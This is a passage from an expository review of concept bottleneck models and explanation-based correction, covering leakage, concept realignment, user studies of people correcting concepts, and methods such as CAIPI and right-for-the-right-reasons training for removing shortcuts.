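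On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, three corrections were enough for near-perfect accuracy at predicting whether annotators had called a face attractive. This result is suspicious because "attractive" may itself have been one of the concepts. It is one of CelebA's 40 attributes, and Chen's team count 40 concepts.

### Letting one correction update the others

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, setting the crest to 1 leaves the scores for the mask and bill unchanged. But these features tend to occur together, so knowing about one should change the estimates of the others. Singhi's team add a small network that takes the partly corrected list and re-estimates only the concepts the user has not corrected, a step they call concept realignment. The new estimates also determine which concept the system asks the user about next. Developers can add the network to a finished model without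 retraining it.

| Accuracy to reach | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
|---|---|---|
| 93.9% on CUB birds | about 24 | about 16 |
| 98% on AwA2, photographs of 50 kinds of animal | 19 | 12 |

Realignment cannot supply information that the concepts lack. In Singhi's version of CelebA, which has eight concepts, accuracy stayed below 38% even after the program had corrected all eight.

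Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, updates the other concepts with an exact probability rule instead of a trained network. The model learns a number of profiles, each a typical combination of concepts, and estimates from the picture how well each profile fits. Suppose there are two profiles for the cardinal photograph:

| Profile | Weight | Crest | Black mask | Thick bill |
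|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crested | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Smooth-headed | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The weighted averages of these probabilities are the original predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. When the user confirms the crest, the model multiplies each weight by that profile's probability of a crest, which gives 0.16 and 0.04. It then rescales these results to add up to 1, so the crested profile has a weight of 0.8. The estimate for the mask rises to 0.96 and the estimate for the bill to 0.92. With these values in the cardinal formula, one correction raises the probability to 0.86 instead of 0.83.

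Park reports that this model gained more from corrections than its competitors on all four datasets tested, including CUB. It was also more accurate on CUB before any corrections, at 72.4% compared with 67.5% for a standard concept bottleneck model.

Mistakes spread in the same way, though. If the user wrongly says that the bird has no crest, the estimates for the mask and bill fall too, and the probability drops to 0.39 instead of the 0.40 it would be without spreading. This extra harm is tiny here but would be larger for more closely linked concepts. Tests with oracle corrections cannot measure this harm, because the oracle never makes a mistake.

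### Correcting a network that has no concept list

Most classifiers in use have no concept layer. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how to correct them anyway, using a fairly small set of pictures with concept annotations:

1. Train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer.
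2. When a user enters concept values, search for new activations from which the probe would predict those values, while changing the original activations as little as possible.
3. Run the rest of the network on the new activations to get a new label.

The second step minimises λ × (mismatch between the probe's predictions and the user's values) + (distance from the original activations). A larger λ gives more weight to matching the user's values and less to staying close to the original activations. In the paper's illustration, the network labels a grizzly bear "otter", and correcting concepts such as "timid" and "fierce" changes the label to "grizzly bear".

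This can work only if the rest of the network uses the features the probe found. Oracle corrections improved an ordinary network's predictions on animal photographs but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray concepts were specific findings from radiologists' reports, and the label was whether the X-ray showed any finding at all, so the true concept values should have been very informative. Laguna's team suggest that the network's predictions may not depend strongly on those concepts. The caption model in the previous section failed in a similar way when researchers edited an attention map that its output did not depend on.

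To fix this, the team edited the activations to match the true concept values and trained the later layers further to predict the right label from them. The X-ray network then responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck model did.

### Why a true correction can raise the error rate

A concept score can carry information about features other than the one it names. Suppose a model's concept list leaves out body colour. During joint training, the model might learn to give thick-billed red birds a bill score of 0.80 and thick-billed brown birds 0.95. Both scores mean "thick bill" to the user, but f treats the first as evidence for a cardinal and the second as evidence for a brown grosbeak. When the user looks at a cardinal and truthfully sets the bill score to 1, the score no longer carries the information about colour, and the label may change to "grosbeak".

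Information leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to the usual training method, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. If the concept list is incomplete, the extra information helps the model predict the label, so training encourages leakage.

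*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts alone. Leakage was large in one of Almudévar's tests, where the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that gave little information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, while a version with a strong penalty on extra information was right 24.9% of the time, so most of the standard model's accuracy came from something other than the named concepts.

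Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could raise a standard model's error rate on datasets where the concepts were informative. Models trained with the penalty responded better to corrections, but the penalty can lower accuracy before any corrections are made. In bird classification, with fewer than half of the concept groups available, the standard model was 77.6% accurate, and the penalised versions ranged from 78.3% with a weak penalty to 73.5% with a strong one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that accuracy rose steadily as a program corrected more groups of concepts.

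According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that gets worse after true corrections must have leakage, but a model that improves may have it too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is harmless. Several models that allow it respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little. The paper's explanation is that the extra information survives if corrections do not overwrite it, as when it passes through a separate channel from the picture to the label.

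Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the conditions proposed for harmless leakage are not a guarantee. A model can come as close as one likes to meeting them and still lose accuracy when it receives true values. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average label error after correcting S − average label error before

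A model may improve once a user has corrected every concept but get worse after only a few corrections, which is all that most users would have time for. Earlier tests often blurred these two cases. Verghese's team found that training a model to do well with every concept corrected reduced harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. Adding a penalty for each correction that raised the error made harm from partial correction much rarer and smaller. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the label.

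### Robots, missing concepts and an imperfect expert

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a correction failed because of leakage, a missing concept or bad annotations. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built an artificial task in which a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types according to their body parts. They wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. They simulated corrections from an oracle that is always right and from an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time.

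The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model. An ordinary network scored 88%.

| Concept list | No corrections | Oracle, up to 1 concept | Oracle, all concepts | Expert, up to 1 concept | Expert, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Concepts that annotators would list from examples | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
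| The annotators' list, with values filled in by software | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |

With the right concepts, one true correction was enough to beat the ordinary network, and further corrections added almost nothing. With the simulated expert, the first correction also helped most, but further corrections lowered accuracy. This is probably because the expert is first asked about a concept the model predicts poorly, and later about concepts the model already predicts better than the expert. As with labels, correcting a concept improves accuracy on it only if the person is right more often than the model. In Koh's bird models, about 97% of concept predictions were already right, so a person who re-entered all of them would have to be more accurate than that to improve the list.

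The second row shows the effect of a missing concept. The rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, but the annotators' list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures. In the test set, 40% of the robots had other foot shapes, so the user had no entry to correct for their feet. Even after the user corrected every listed concept, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

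In the third row, true corrections sharply reduced accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński's team "corrected" the models with their own answers by rounding each score to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, yet accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the oracle. The models had evidently been relying on the exact scores. The team saw the same drop on two real datasets, so developers who use software to annotate concepts should run this test before allowing corrections.

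How much correction helps depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong, as well as how many. A language model that corrected the concepts from the pictures was right about 80% of the time, like the simulated expert. But across the first two concept lists in the table, the expert achieved 42% of the oracle's improvement and the language model only 11%. When the list contained exactly the concepts in the rule, the language model's corrections lowered accuracy from 84.5% to between 83.5% and 83.9%. Most of its errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

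### Checking concepts only in deferred cases

A system with a confidence threshold could have a person check a few concepts in a doubtful picture rather than judge the whole picture. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which the model had to label valid or invalid. Each of a board's 27 concepts was whether a particular row, column or block contained every digit exactly once. The model could label boards automatically only if it kept its accuracy on those boards at 99%. It deferred the other boards so that a person could check some of their concepts.

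The team subtract the cost of those checks from the benefit:

work saved = share of boards labelled by the model − average share of concepts that people check per board

For example, checking three of the 27 concepts takes 11% of the work of a full check. If one board in five needs this, the average per board is about 2% of a full check.

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Boards labelled by the model | Work saved |
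|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| All | 88.5% | 74.5% |

These figures are for a standard concept bottleneck model and clear pictures. An ordinary network could label only 2.6% of the boards at the required accuracy, so most of the saving came from the concept layer and little from the checks. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the apparent loss from checking everything could be due to chance. Two of the other three designs did save significantly more work with up to three checks than with none.

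In three of the four designs, between 38% and 49% of the deferred boards stayed deferred even after all 27 concepts had been checked. Those checks are enough to settle every board, because a board is invalid if any check fails, but the learned label function f still had low confidence on boards with only a few errors. A developer who knows the rule could write it into f by hand and avoid the problem.

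Checks were more useful when the pictures were blurry. Without checks, the standard model saved 58.8% of the work, and with up to three checks per deferred board it saved 66.6%. Each concept prediction was only a few points less accurate than on clear pictures, but small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each prediction is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards contain at least one error. At an error rate of 3%, 56% do.

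The measure assumes that every check takes the same amount of time and that every answer is correct. These assumptions are reasonable for checking a row of Sudoku digits, but less so for a bird's plumage or a shadow on an X-ray.

### Editing a caption instead of a list

A fixed concept list covers only the features its designers chose. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with ordinary sentences. A model that handles both pictures and text writes several captions for each picture, and a program removes any class names. A text classifier then predicts the label from the captions alone. It was right on 76.9% of CUB's bird pictures. To correct a prediction, a user can add or change a phrase in the captions, such as one about the bird's crest, and run the text classifier again.

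The team tested such edits on the 20 classes in each dataset that the classifier most often got wrong. A program added one phrase to every caption, and the classifier made a new prediction.

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| CUB birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

However, the program chose the phrase by looking up the true class and taking the phrase that counted most towards it. An unaided person would have to notice the telling feature in the picture without knowing the answer, so the gains do not show what people could achieve. The program also did not check whether the feature was visible in the picture. Even with this help, the classifier mislabelled 44.5% of the birds.

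## Do people's concept corrections lead to better decisions?

In most tests of concept correction, an oracle supplies the correct values, but a person has to notice that a value is wrong, know the right one, make the effort to enter it and then decide how much to trust the new label. Two recent papers tested this whole sequence with people. Neither found clear evidence that being able to correct concepts made people's decisions more accurate.

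### Skin doctors with sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to judge 10 photographs each. Every photograph showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a label and scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right on seven of the ten photographs, compared with 88.5% of the full test set.

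Each concept had a slider running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model recomputed its label whenever someone moved a slider. Half the participants also saw heatmaps. Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes across 32 of the 120 judgements, and 14 of those changes altered the model's label.

People who made corrections were right in 55 of 70 judgements (78.6%), and those who made none were right in 39 of 50 (78.0%), so one different answer could have reversed the order. The group with heatmaps scored 81.7% and the group without them 75.0%, but that difference was not significant either.

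All these figures are above the model's 70%, but everyone judged the photographs with both the model and the sliders, so the doctors might have done just as well alone. Furby and colleagues also note that the participants had no patient history and only one image of each case, so the task was harder in some ways than clinical work.

### Blackjack players and a model that reads the cards

The second experiment had 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game without help. In the other 14, a model read the cards from a picture and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand, whether an ace counted as 11, and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

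Half the participants used a model that was right on 98.9% of test pictures. The other half used one that was right on 81.3%, because the team had trained it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. Each half had four groups of 13 people. One group saw only the recommended move, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and the last had both sliders and heatmaps.

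| What people saw and did | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, made no corrections | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, made corrections | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, made no corrections | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, made corrections | 83.4% | 86.6% |

People who saw the concepts chose significantly better moves than people who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-sided). Making corrections had no significant effect. The largest difference was with the inaccurate model and no heatmaps, where people who made corrections scored nearly nine points higher than those who didn't. However, this comparison splits a single group of 13 people.

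The two rows of overall averages in the paper are probably swapped. The averages are listed as 83.3% for people who made corrections and 84.7% for the rest, but all four subgroups who made corrections scored above 83.3%, and according to the text, people who made corrections tended to do better.

Of the 52 people with sliders, 23 used them. They made 243 changes, about two-thirds of them with the inaccurate model. Only 29 of the 243 changes altered the recommended move.

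### More accurate concepts without a more accurate label

Furby and colleagues also checked how corrections affected the model's own answers. In the skin task, people's changes generally improved the concept values or left them about as accurate, but the model's label was mostly no better and sometimes worse. Only the inaccurate blackjack model's recommendations stayed as good or improved. The accurate blackjack model already had 99.8% of its concepts right, so almost any change would introduce an error.

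Many of these changes were probably not meant as corrections. The team counted a change as an error correction only if the person moved that concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. By this rule, 45 of the 93 changes in the skin task and 160 of the 243 in blackjack were something else, such as trying a value to see what would happen. Blackjack players returned the slider to near its starting point 60 times. A fall in the model's accuracy while people are trying out values doesn't show that their considered corrections are bad.

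### Agreement with the model is a poor measure of success

Furby's team used agreement with the model as a sign of trust. In the skin task, people agreed with the model's original label on 81.8% of the photographs where they made no corrections and 65.6% of those where they did. The rate with corrections is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, and the team concluded that corrections helped people trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted.

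This doesn't follow. Someone can agree with a 70% accurate model 70% of the time and still agree on photographs it labels wrongly. People may also have moved the sliders because they already doubted the label.

On the corrected photographs, agreement with the model's final label was 65.6%. It rose to 78.1% under a broader measure that counted an answer as agreement if it matched any label the model had shown for that photograph. But there were only two possible diagnoses, so once a correction had changed the label, either answer counted as agreement.

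The blackjack results have a similar problem. On the broader measure, agreement was 86.7% where people made corrections and 77.1% where they didn't, which the team took as a sign of greater trust and possible over-trust. But agreement with the original recommendation was almost the same in both cases, at 76.7% and 77.1%. Some players may have changed the concepts until the model recommended the move they already preferred. The team did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong recommendations, which is needed to detect over-reliance.

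### A larger test with sparrows and emails

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* describes the most recent direct test, which was also much larger. In one experiment, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. In the other, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The email experiment did not use images, but it tested vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure" or "operational tone".

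The researchers assigned most participants at random to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could correct. Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. In the last condition, clicking a concept switched it fully on or off, and the model recomputed its label. A second click restored the concept's original score.

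Each person judged 10 items, of which the model had labelled eight correctly and two wrongly. That 80% is close to the model's actual accuracy on the sparrows, 81.4%, so the results need less adjustment than those from test sets where half the labels were wrong. There were only two classes, so anyone who rejected a wrong label also gave the right one, and the earlier gap between rejecting a label and replacing it does not arise.

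| Support | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Emails, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | 83% |
| Label and correctable concepts | 83% | 89% | 83% |

In the sparrow task, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. In the email task, all three kinds of support helped. The three supported groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in either task.

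The last two rows are the best test of correction because they differ only in whether people could click the boxes. Their results differed by one point on sparrows and not at all on emails. The sparrow result is compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a five-point gain, by a rough calculation from the published odds ratio. Correction may therefore help a little, but it is unlikely to help the average user much in this task.

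### Did the sparrow team beat the model?

People who could correct the concepts scored 83%, compared with 73% for people alone and 80% for the model. They rejected 60% of the wrong labels and 11% of the right ones, a ratio of about 5.5. Breaking even with an 80% accurate model requires a ratio of 4, and at these rates, people would improve on any model less than about 85% accurate. This looks like complementarity, but the paper reports no test of whether 83% is reliably higher than 80%. The pictures also came from a pool of only 20, all chosen because the six features were clearly visible.

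Most of the benefit came from sparrows that the model had labelled correctly. On the wrongly labelled ones, judging from the overall figures, people without support were right about 70% of the time, against 60% with correctable concepts and 50% to 55% with the other two kinds of support. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests, but they suggest over-reliance. With emails, by contrast, read-only concepts helped people resist wrong labels. People who saw these concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

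Part of the benefit on sparrows may have come from a short identification guide rather than the model's concept scores. Before starting, people in the two concept groups read which species each feature indicates, such as a striped chest for a Savannah sparrow. They could have used this guide even while ignoring the coloured boxes. The other groups saw only three example photographs of each species. A label-only group with the same guide would have shown how much it contributed.

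The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited for the sparrow task, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without support, perhaps because they were less used to reading text on the screen. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, in which case the comparison understates how much the model helped.

### Careful people may be the ones who make corrections

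Of the 86 people who could correct the sparrow concepts, 30 never did. Together, the 86 changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly used the boxes as intended. Their decisions were right on 88% of the pictures where they changed something and 79% of the others. With emails, people changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and their accuracy was about the same whether or not they changed anything.

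Excluding the 30 people who never clicked raises the correctable-concepts group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* takes this as evidence that correction helps people who use it. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful from the start, whereas the label-only group still included its careless members.

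The paper accepts that this may explain part of the result, but argues that it can't explain all of it, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails. The results in its supplement are less clear. With sparrows, leaving out the people who never clicked raised the group's odds of a right answer from about 1.4 to 1.9 times those of the label-only group. With emails, it raised them from about 1.15 to 1.4 times. Self-selection would explain why the email group also improved, though less, in a task where making a correction had no measurable effect on the answer.

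Comparing the same person's answers with and without corrections gives better evidence. Among people who made at least one correction to a sparrow, the odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high on the pictures they corrected, after adjustment for differences between people and pictures. But the corrections may not have caused this difference. A person who switches on "striped chest" has seen the stripes and, after reading the guide, already knows which species they suggest, so the correction may only be a sign that the person looked carefully.

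Letting people correct the model's concepts may also make them less likely to reject a correct label because some concepts are wrong. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model had labelled correctly, people who could only read the concepts tended to reject the label more often as the number of wrong concepts grew. People who could correct the concepts showed no such tendency, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042).

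### People are often unsure about the concepts

A person looking at a half-hidden bird is often unsure of its features, unlike an oracle, which is certain of every answer. To measure this uncertainty, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 online participants to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants selected the options they thought possible and dragged a bar to give each one a probability. This produced 4,984 descriptions.

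Most people's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple, but a few people's were very badly calibrated. On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and they often rounded to 0% or 100%. They also rarely chose "buff", an unfamiliar word for a yellowish brown, even when it fitted. However, Collins's team judged the answers against typical values for each species, so some apparent mistakes may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

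The team then used the answers to correct models trained on bird concepts. Some uncertain answers turned a wrong label into the right one, and others did the reverse. Training the models on uncertain concept values reduced the problem but did not remove it. The participants never saw a model's label, so the experiment tested the quality of their corrections, not their final decisions.

Uncertain answers can distort a model's prediction. In the cardinal example from the previous section, confirming the crest raised the probability of "cardinal" from 0.50 to 0.83. If a person is only 70% sure of the crest and sets it to 0.7, the probability rises to 0.73. But if the head is hidden and the person enters 0.5 to mean "I can't tell", the probability still rises to 0.65 even though the person has added no information, because the model's own score for the crest was only 0.2.

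An interface therefore needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's score unchanged. Furby's sliders encouraged intermediate values, whereas the sparrow boxes allowed only yes, no or no change. Describing confidence in words is not a simple solution either. The original annotators of the CUB bird pictures could mark an answer as "probably" right, and Collins and colleagues found that the number they assigned to "probably" sometimes heavily influenced the effect of corrections.

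### Why do people gain less than an oracle?

With the true concept values, the sparrow model labelled all 59 of its test pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% when it used its own predictions. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same values and the researchers chose six features that differ between the two species. Any one true value was enough to identify the species, so the participants' 83% is less disappointing than it looks beside the perfect score.

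The email model, by contrast, classified about 93% of its test emails correctly with the true concepts and 92.3% with the concepts it predicted. Even perfect corrections would have added almost nothing, so the lack of benefit from people's corrections doesn't mean that they corrected badly. Developers can run this comparison before recruiting anyone, to avoid testing an interface on a model that corrections can barely improve.

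**People made too few corrections**, which explains much of the gap on sparrows. Suppose two of the six boxes are wrong, the most the researchers found on any picture with a correct label. At the observed rates, people would fix an average of 0.66 wrong boxes per picture and spoil 0.2 right ones, leaving about 1.5 wrong. Roughly three in four changes would be right, but most of the mistakes would remain. Even the people who used the boxes changed only about half of the wrong ones.

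This explains Furby's results less well. Only about 15% of the changes in the skin task and 12% of those in blackjack altered the model's label, and further changes did not reliably make the model more accurate. Asking those participants for more corrections might therefore have achieved little.

**Mistaken or uncertain corrections** do the most harm when the model's concepts are already accurate. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) tested a model that learns which concepts to leave to a person, much as a deferral system learns which whole images to leave. They simulated people who made realistic mistakes about bird concepts but always knew the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and asking about both concepts and species was no better than asking about species alone. Someone who knows the species has little need for the concepts,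 so the result may not hold for beginners.

Participants' mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Furby's skin task, the concepts often became more accurate while the label did not, and the participants who worked on sparrows mostly made correct changes.

Furby's team favour the explanation that the model and the participants gave weight to different concepts. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) offer some support in *Selective Concept Models*. They asked people to choose useful concepts for 900 bird pictures, and found that people preferred different concepts and struggled to pick the most informative ones. Someone might carefully correct a feature that is easy to see but hardly affects the label.

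Furby's team did not measure which concepts participants relied on, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Information leakage would produce the same result, and so would a slider left halfway if such values were rare in training.

The concept a person is asked about can also differ from the one the model learned. The sparrow model learned the dataset's feature "brown crown", which describes colour. The researchers renamed it "crested head" and told participants that it meant a small tuft or raised group of feathers. They also renamed a feature describing the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, as "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant could therefore describe the bird accurately and still give the model a wrong value for the feature it had learned.

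Researchers could help separate these explanations by entering the true values for the concepts each person chose to change, then recomputing the label. If the label became much more accurate, people had chosen useful concepts but entered wrong values. Otherwise, they had chosen concepts with little influence, or the model handled true values badly. Correcting every other wrong concept too would then show how much accuracy people lost by stopping too early. Neither paper reports such a test.

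## Can a correction improve the model's answers on later images?

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a classifier to tell horses from cats, dogs, birds and buses. Some of the horse photographs had a line of text in the bottom-left corner naming the source, and heatmaps showed that the classifier used this text to recognise horses. The label on these photographs is correct, as with a cardinal recognised by the feeder it sits on, so there is nothing to override. But the classifier may miss a horse without the text, or call a cat with the text a horse.

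The text is a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the right label in the training pictures but not in general.

### A loop of explaining, correcting and retraining

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced explanatory interactive learning, which can remove such shortcuts. Their method, CAIPI, starts with a few labelled pictures and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats five steps:

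1. Train the classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Pick an unlabelled picture that should teach it a lot, such as one it is unsure about.
3. Show a person the picture, the predicted label and an explanation.
4. Let the person correct the label or the explanation.
5. Add the picture to the labelled set, along with any new training pictures made from the correction.

If the label is wrong, the person only has to enter the right one. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that region. This repeats until the model is good enough or the person runs out of time.

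The second step may hide the fault that the loop is meant to find. A classifier that has learned a shortcut is often very confident on images that contain it, so people may seldom see those images if a rule picks the ones the classifier is unsure about.

CAIPI produces its explanations with LIME, a method that divides the picture into patches and hides different combinations of them. LIME uses the resulting changes in the classifier's score to estimate how much each patch contributed.

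Explanations seem to help people notice a wrong reason behind a right answer. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model learning to sort tiny black-and-white grids. The model gave the same answers in each version of the experiment, and its last answers were always right. With no explanations, 35% of the students believed the model had learned the correct rule. The figure was 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right squares and 12% when they never did. The students only watched, so the experiment did not test their corrections.

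### Altered copies of the picture

Suppose a person marks two regions of the cardinal photograph as irrelevant, the feeder's pole and its tray. For each marked region, CAIPI makes c copies of the picture that differ only in that region. With c = 3, it adds six pictures, all labelled "cardinal".

A small example shows why this works. Let the score for "cardinal" be

score = w₁ × beak + w₂ × feeder

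where both features are 1 in the original picture. The weights (1, 0), which use only the beak, and (0, 1), which use only the feeder, both give a score of 1, so the original picture can't tell them apart. In a copy with the feeder removed, the first model still scores 1 but the second scores 0. As the copy is also labelled "cardinal", training now favours the beak.

CAIPI can fill the marked region with random values, another chosen value, or the same region from another picture of the same class. The last option is risky when the model relies on a shortcut. For example, if every cardinal in the training set sits on a feeder, the replacement will probably show a feeder too.

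### A penalty on the marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the pictures alone and change the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term rewards right answers. For picture n, yₙₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The term shrinks as the true class gets a higher probability.
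- The second term rewards right reasons. Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of picture n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a slight change in that pixel's value, xₙ_d, would change the log probabilities, added up over the classes. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction.
- The third term keeps the model's weights, θᵢ, small, which is a common precaution against overfitting.

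In most of their tests, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000. If the derivative at one marked pixel is 0.02, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4, which is about the value of the first term when the model gives the true class a probability of 67%. Halving the derivative to 0.01 cuts the penalty to 0.1.

Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures. This fails if the held-out pictures contain the same shortcut, because the model that uses it will score highest. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but a much larger value made the model no more accurate than random guessing.

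The loss doesn't require the model to be sensitive to the relevant pixels, because a confident model's output may barely change after a small change anywhere in the image, and nobody knows in advance how large the derivative should be. Omitting this requirement also makes the person's job easier, since saying that a feeder is irrelevant takes less knowledge than saying exactly what identifies a cardinal.

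### Recovering from a planted shortcut

Both methods work well when researchers plant the shortcut themselves. Ross's team put a small grey square in one corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test pictures, the shades were random. The network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

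Teso and Kersting planted similar squares in pictures of clothing.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| CAIPI, 1 altered copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| CAIPI, 3 copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| CAIPI, 5 copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 89.8% | 85.3% |

In both tests, a program that knew where the squares were, not a person, supplied perfect corrections for the whole training set. A person would have had to mark tens of thousands of images to do the same. Far fewer may be enough. On a simpler set of 5-by-5-pixel images, Ross's team could switch the model from one rule to another by marking about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

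They also tried a version that needs no marks. It trains a model, treats the pixels that model is most sensitive to as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to rely on other pixels. After a few rounds, an expert could choose the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second model already reached ordinary accuracy, but they did not test whether experts would pick it.

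Without a planted shortcut, the benefit can disappear. *CAIPI in Practice* (Slany, Ott and colleagues, 2022) used CAIPI to separate chest scans from abdomen scans and pullovers from T-shirts, with zero, one, three or five altered copies per correction. The best accuracy in each run was between 94.1% and 97.5%, and more copies didn't tend to raise it. The explanations also didn't overlap any better with the regions the team had marked as correct.

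These tasks left little room for improvement, since the model did just as well without the copies. Slany's team also made the copies unusually, by cutting out the relevant part of each image and resizing, rotating and moving it, rather than altering the irrelevant regions. The copies therefore looked unlike the centred images in the test set. This makes the result weak evidence against CAIPI itself, but it suggests that correcting explanations helps little when the model has no serious shortcut to unlearn.

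### Better answers or only a better heatmap?

After simulated feedback marked the source text in the horse photographs, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it. But accuracy on the test photographs fell from 78% to 73%.

The clean heatmap is poor evidence that the model had stopped using the text, because the training penalised the same gradients that the heatmap displays. A gradient measures only the effect of a slight change. Suppose the score for "horse" rises steeply as the text becomes visible and then levels off. Once the text is fully visible, fading it a little barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero and the corner stays dark in the heatmap. Removing the text completely could still change the label.

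The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret too. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the text was probably still a useful clue. A model that ignored it would lose accuracy there even if it did better elsewhere. Testing both models on horses without the text, and on other animals with it, would show which one had learned to recognise horses rather than the text.

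Schramowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on sugar-beet leaves. The classifier had to tell healthy leaf samples from ones the team had infected with a fungus, using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some that people cannot see. It was 99% accurate, but for infected leaves the heatmaps highlighted the agar, the jelly the samples lay on. The agar under infected samples reflected light slightly differently, so the classifier could get the right answer without using the leaf.

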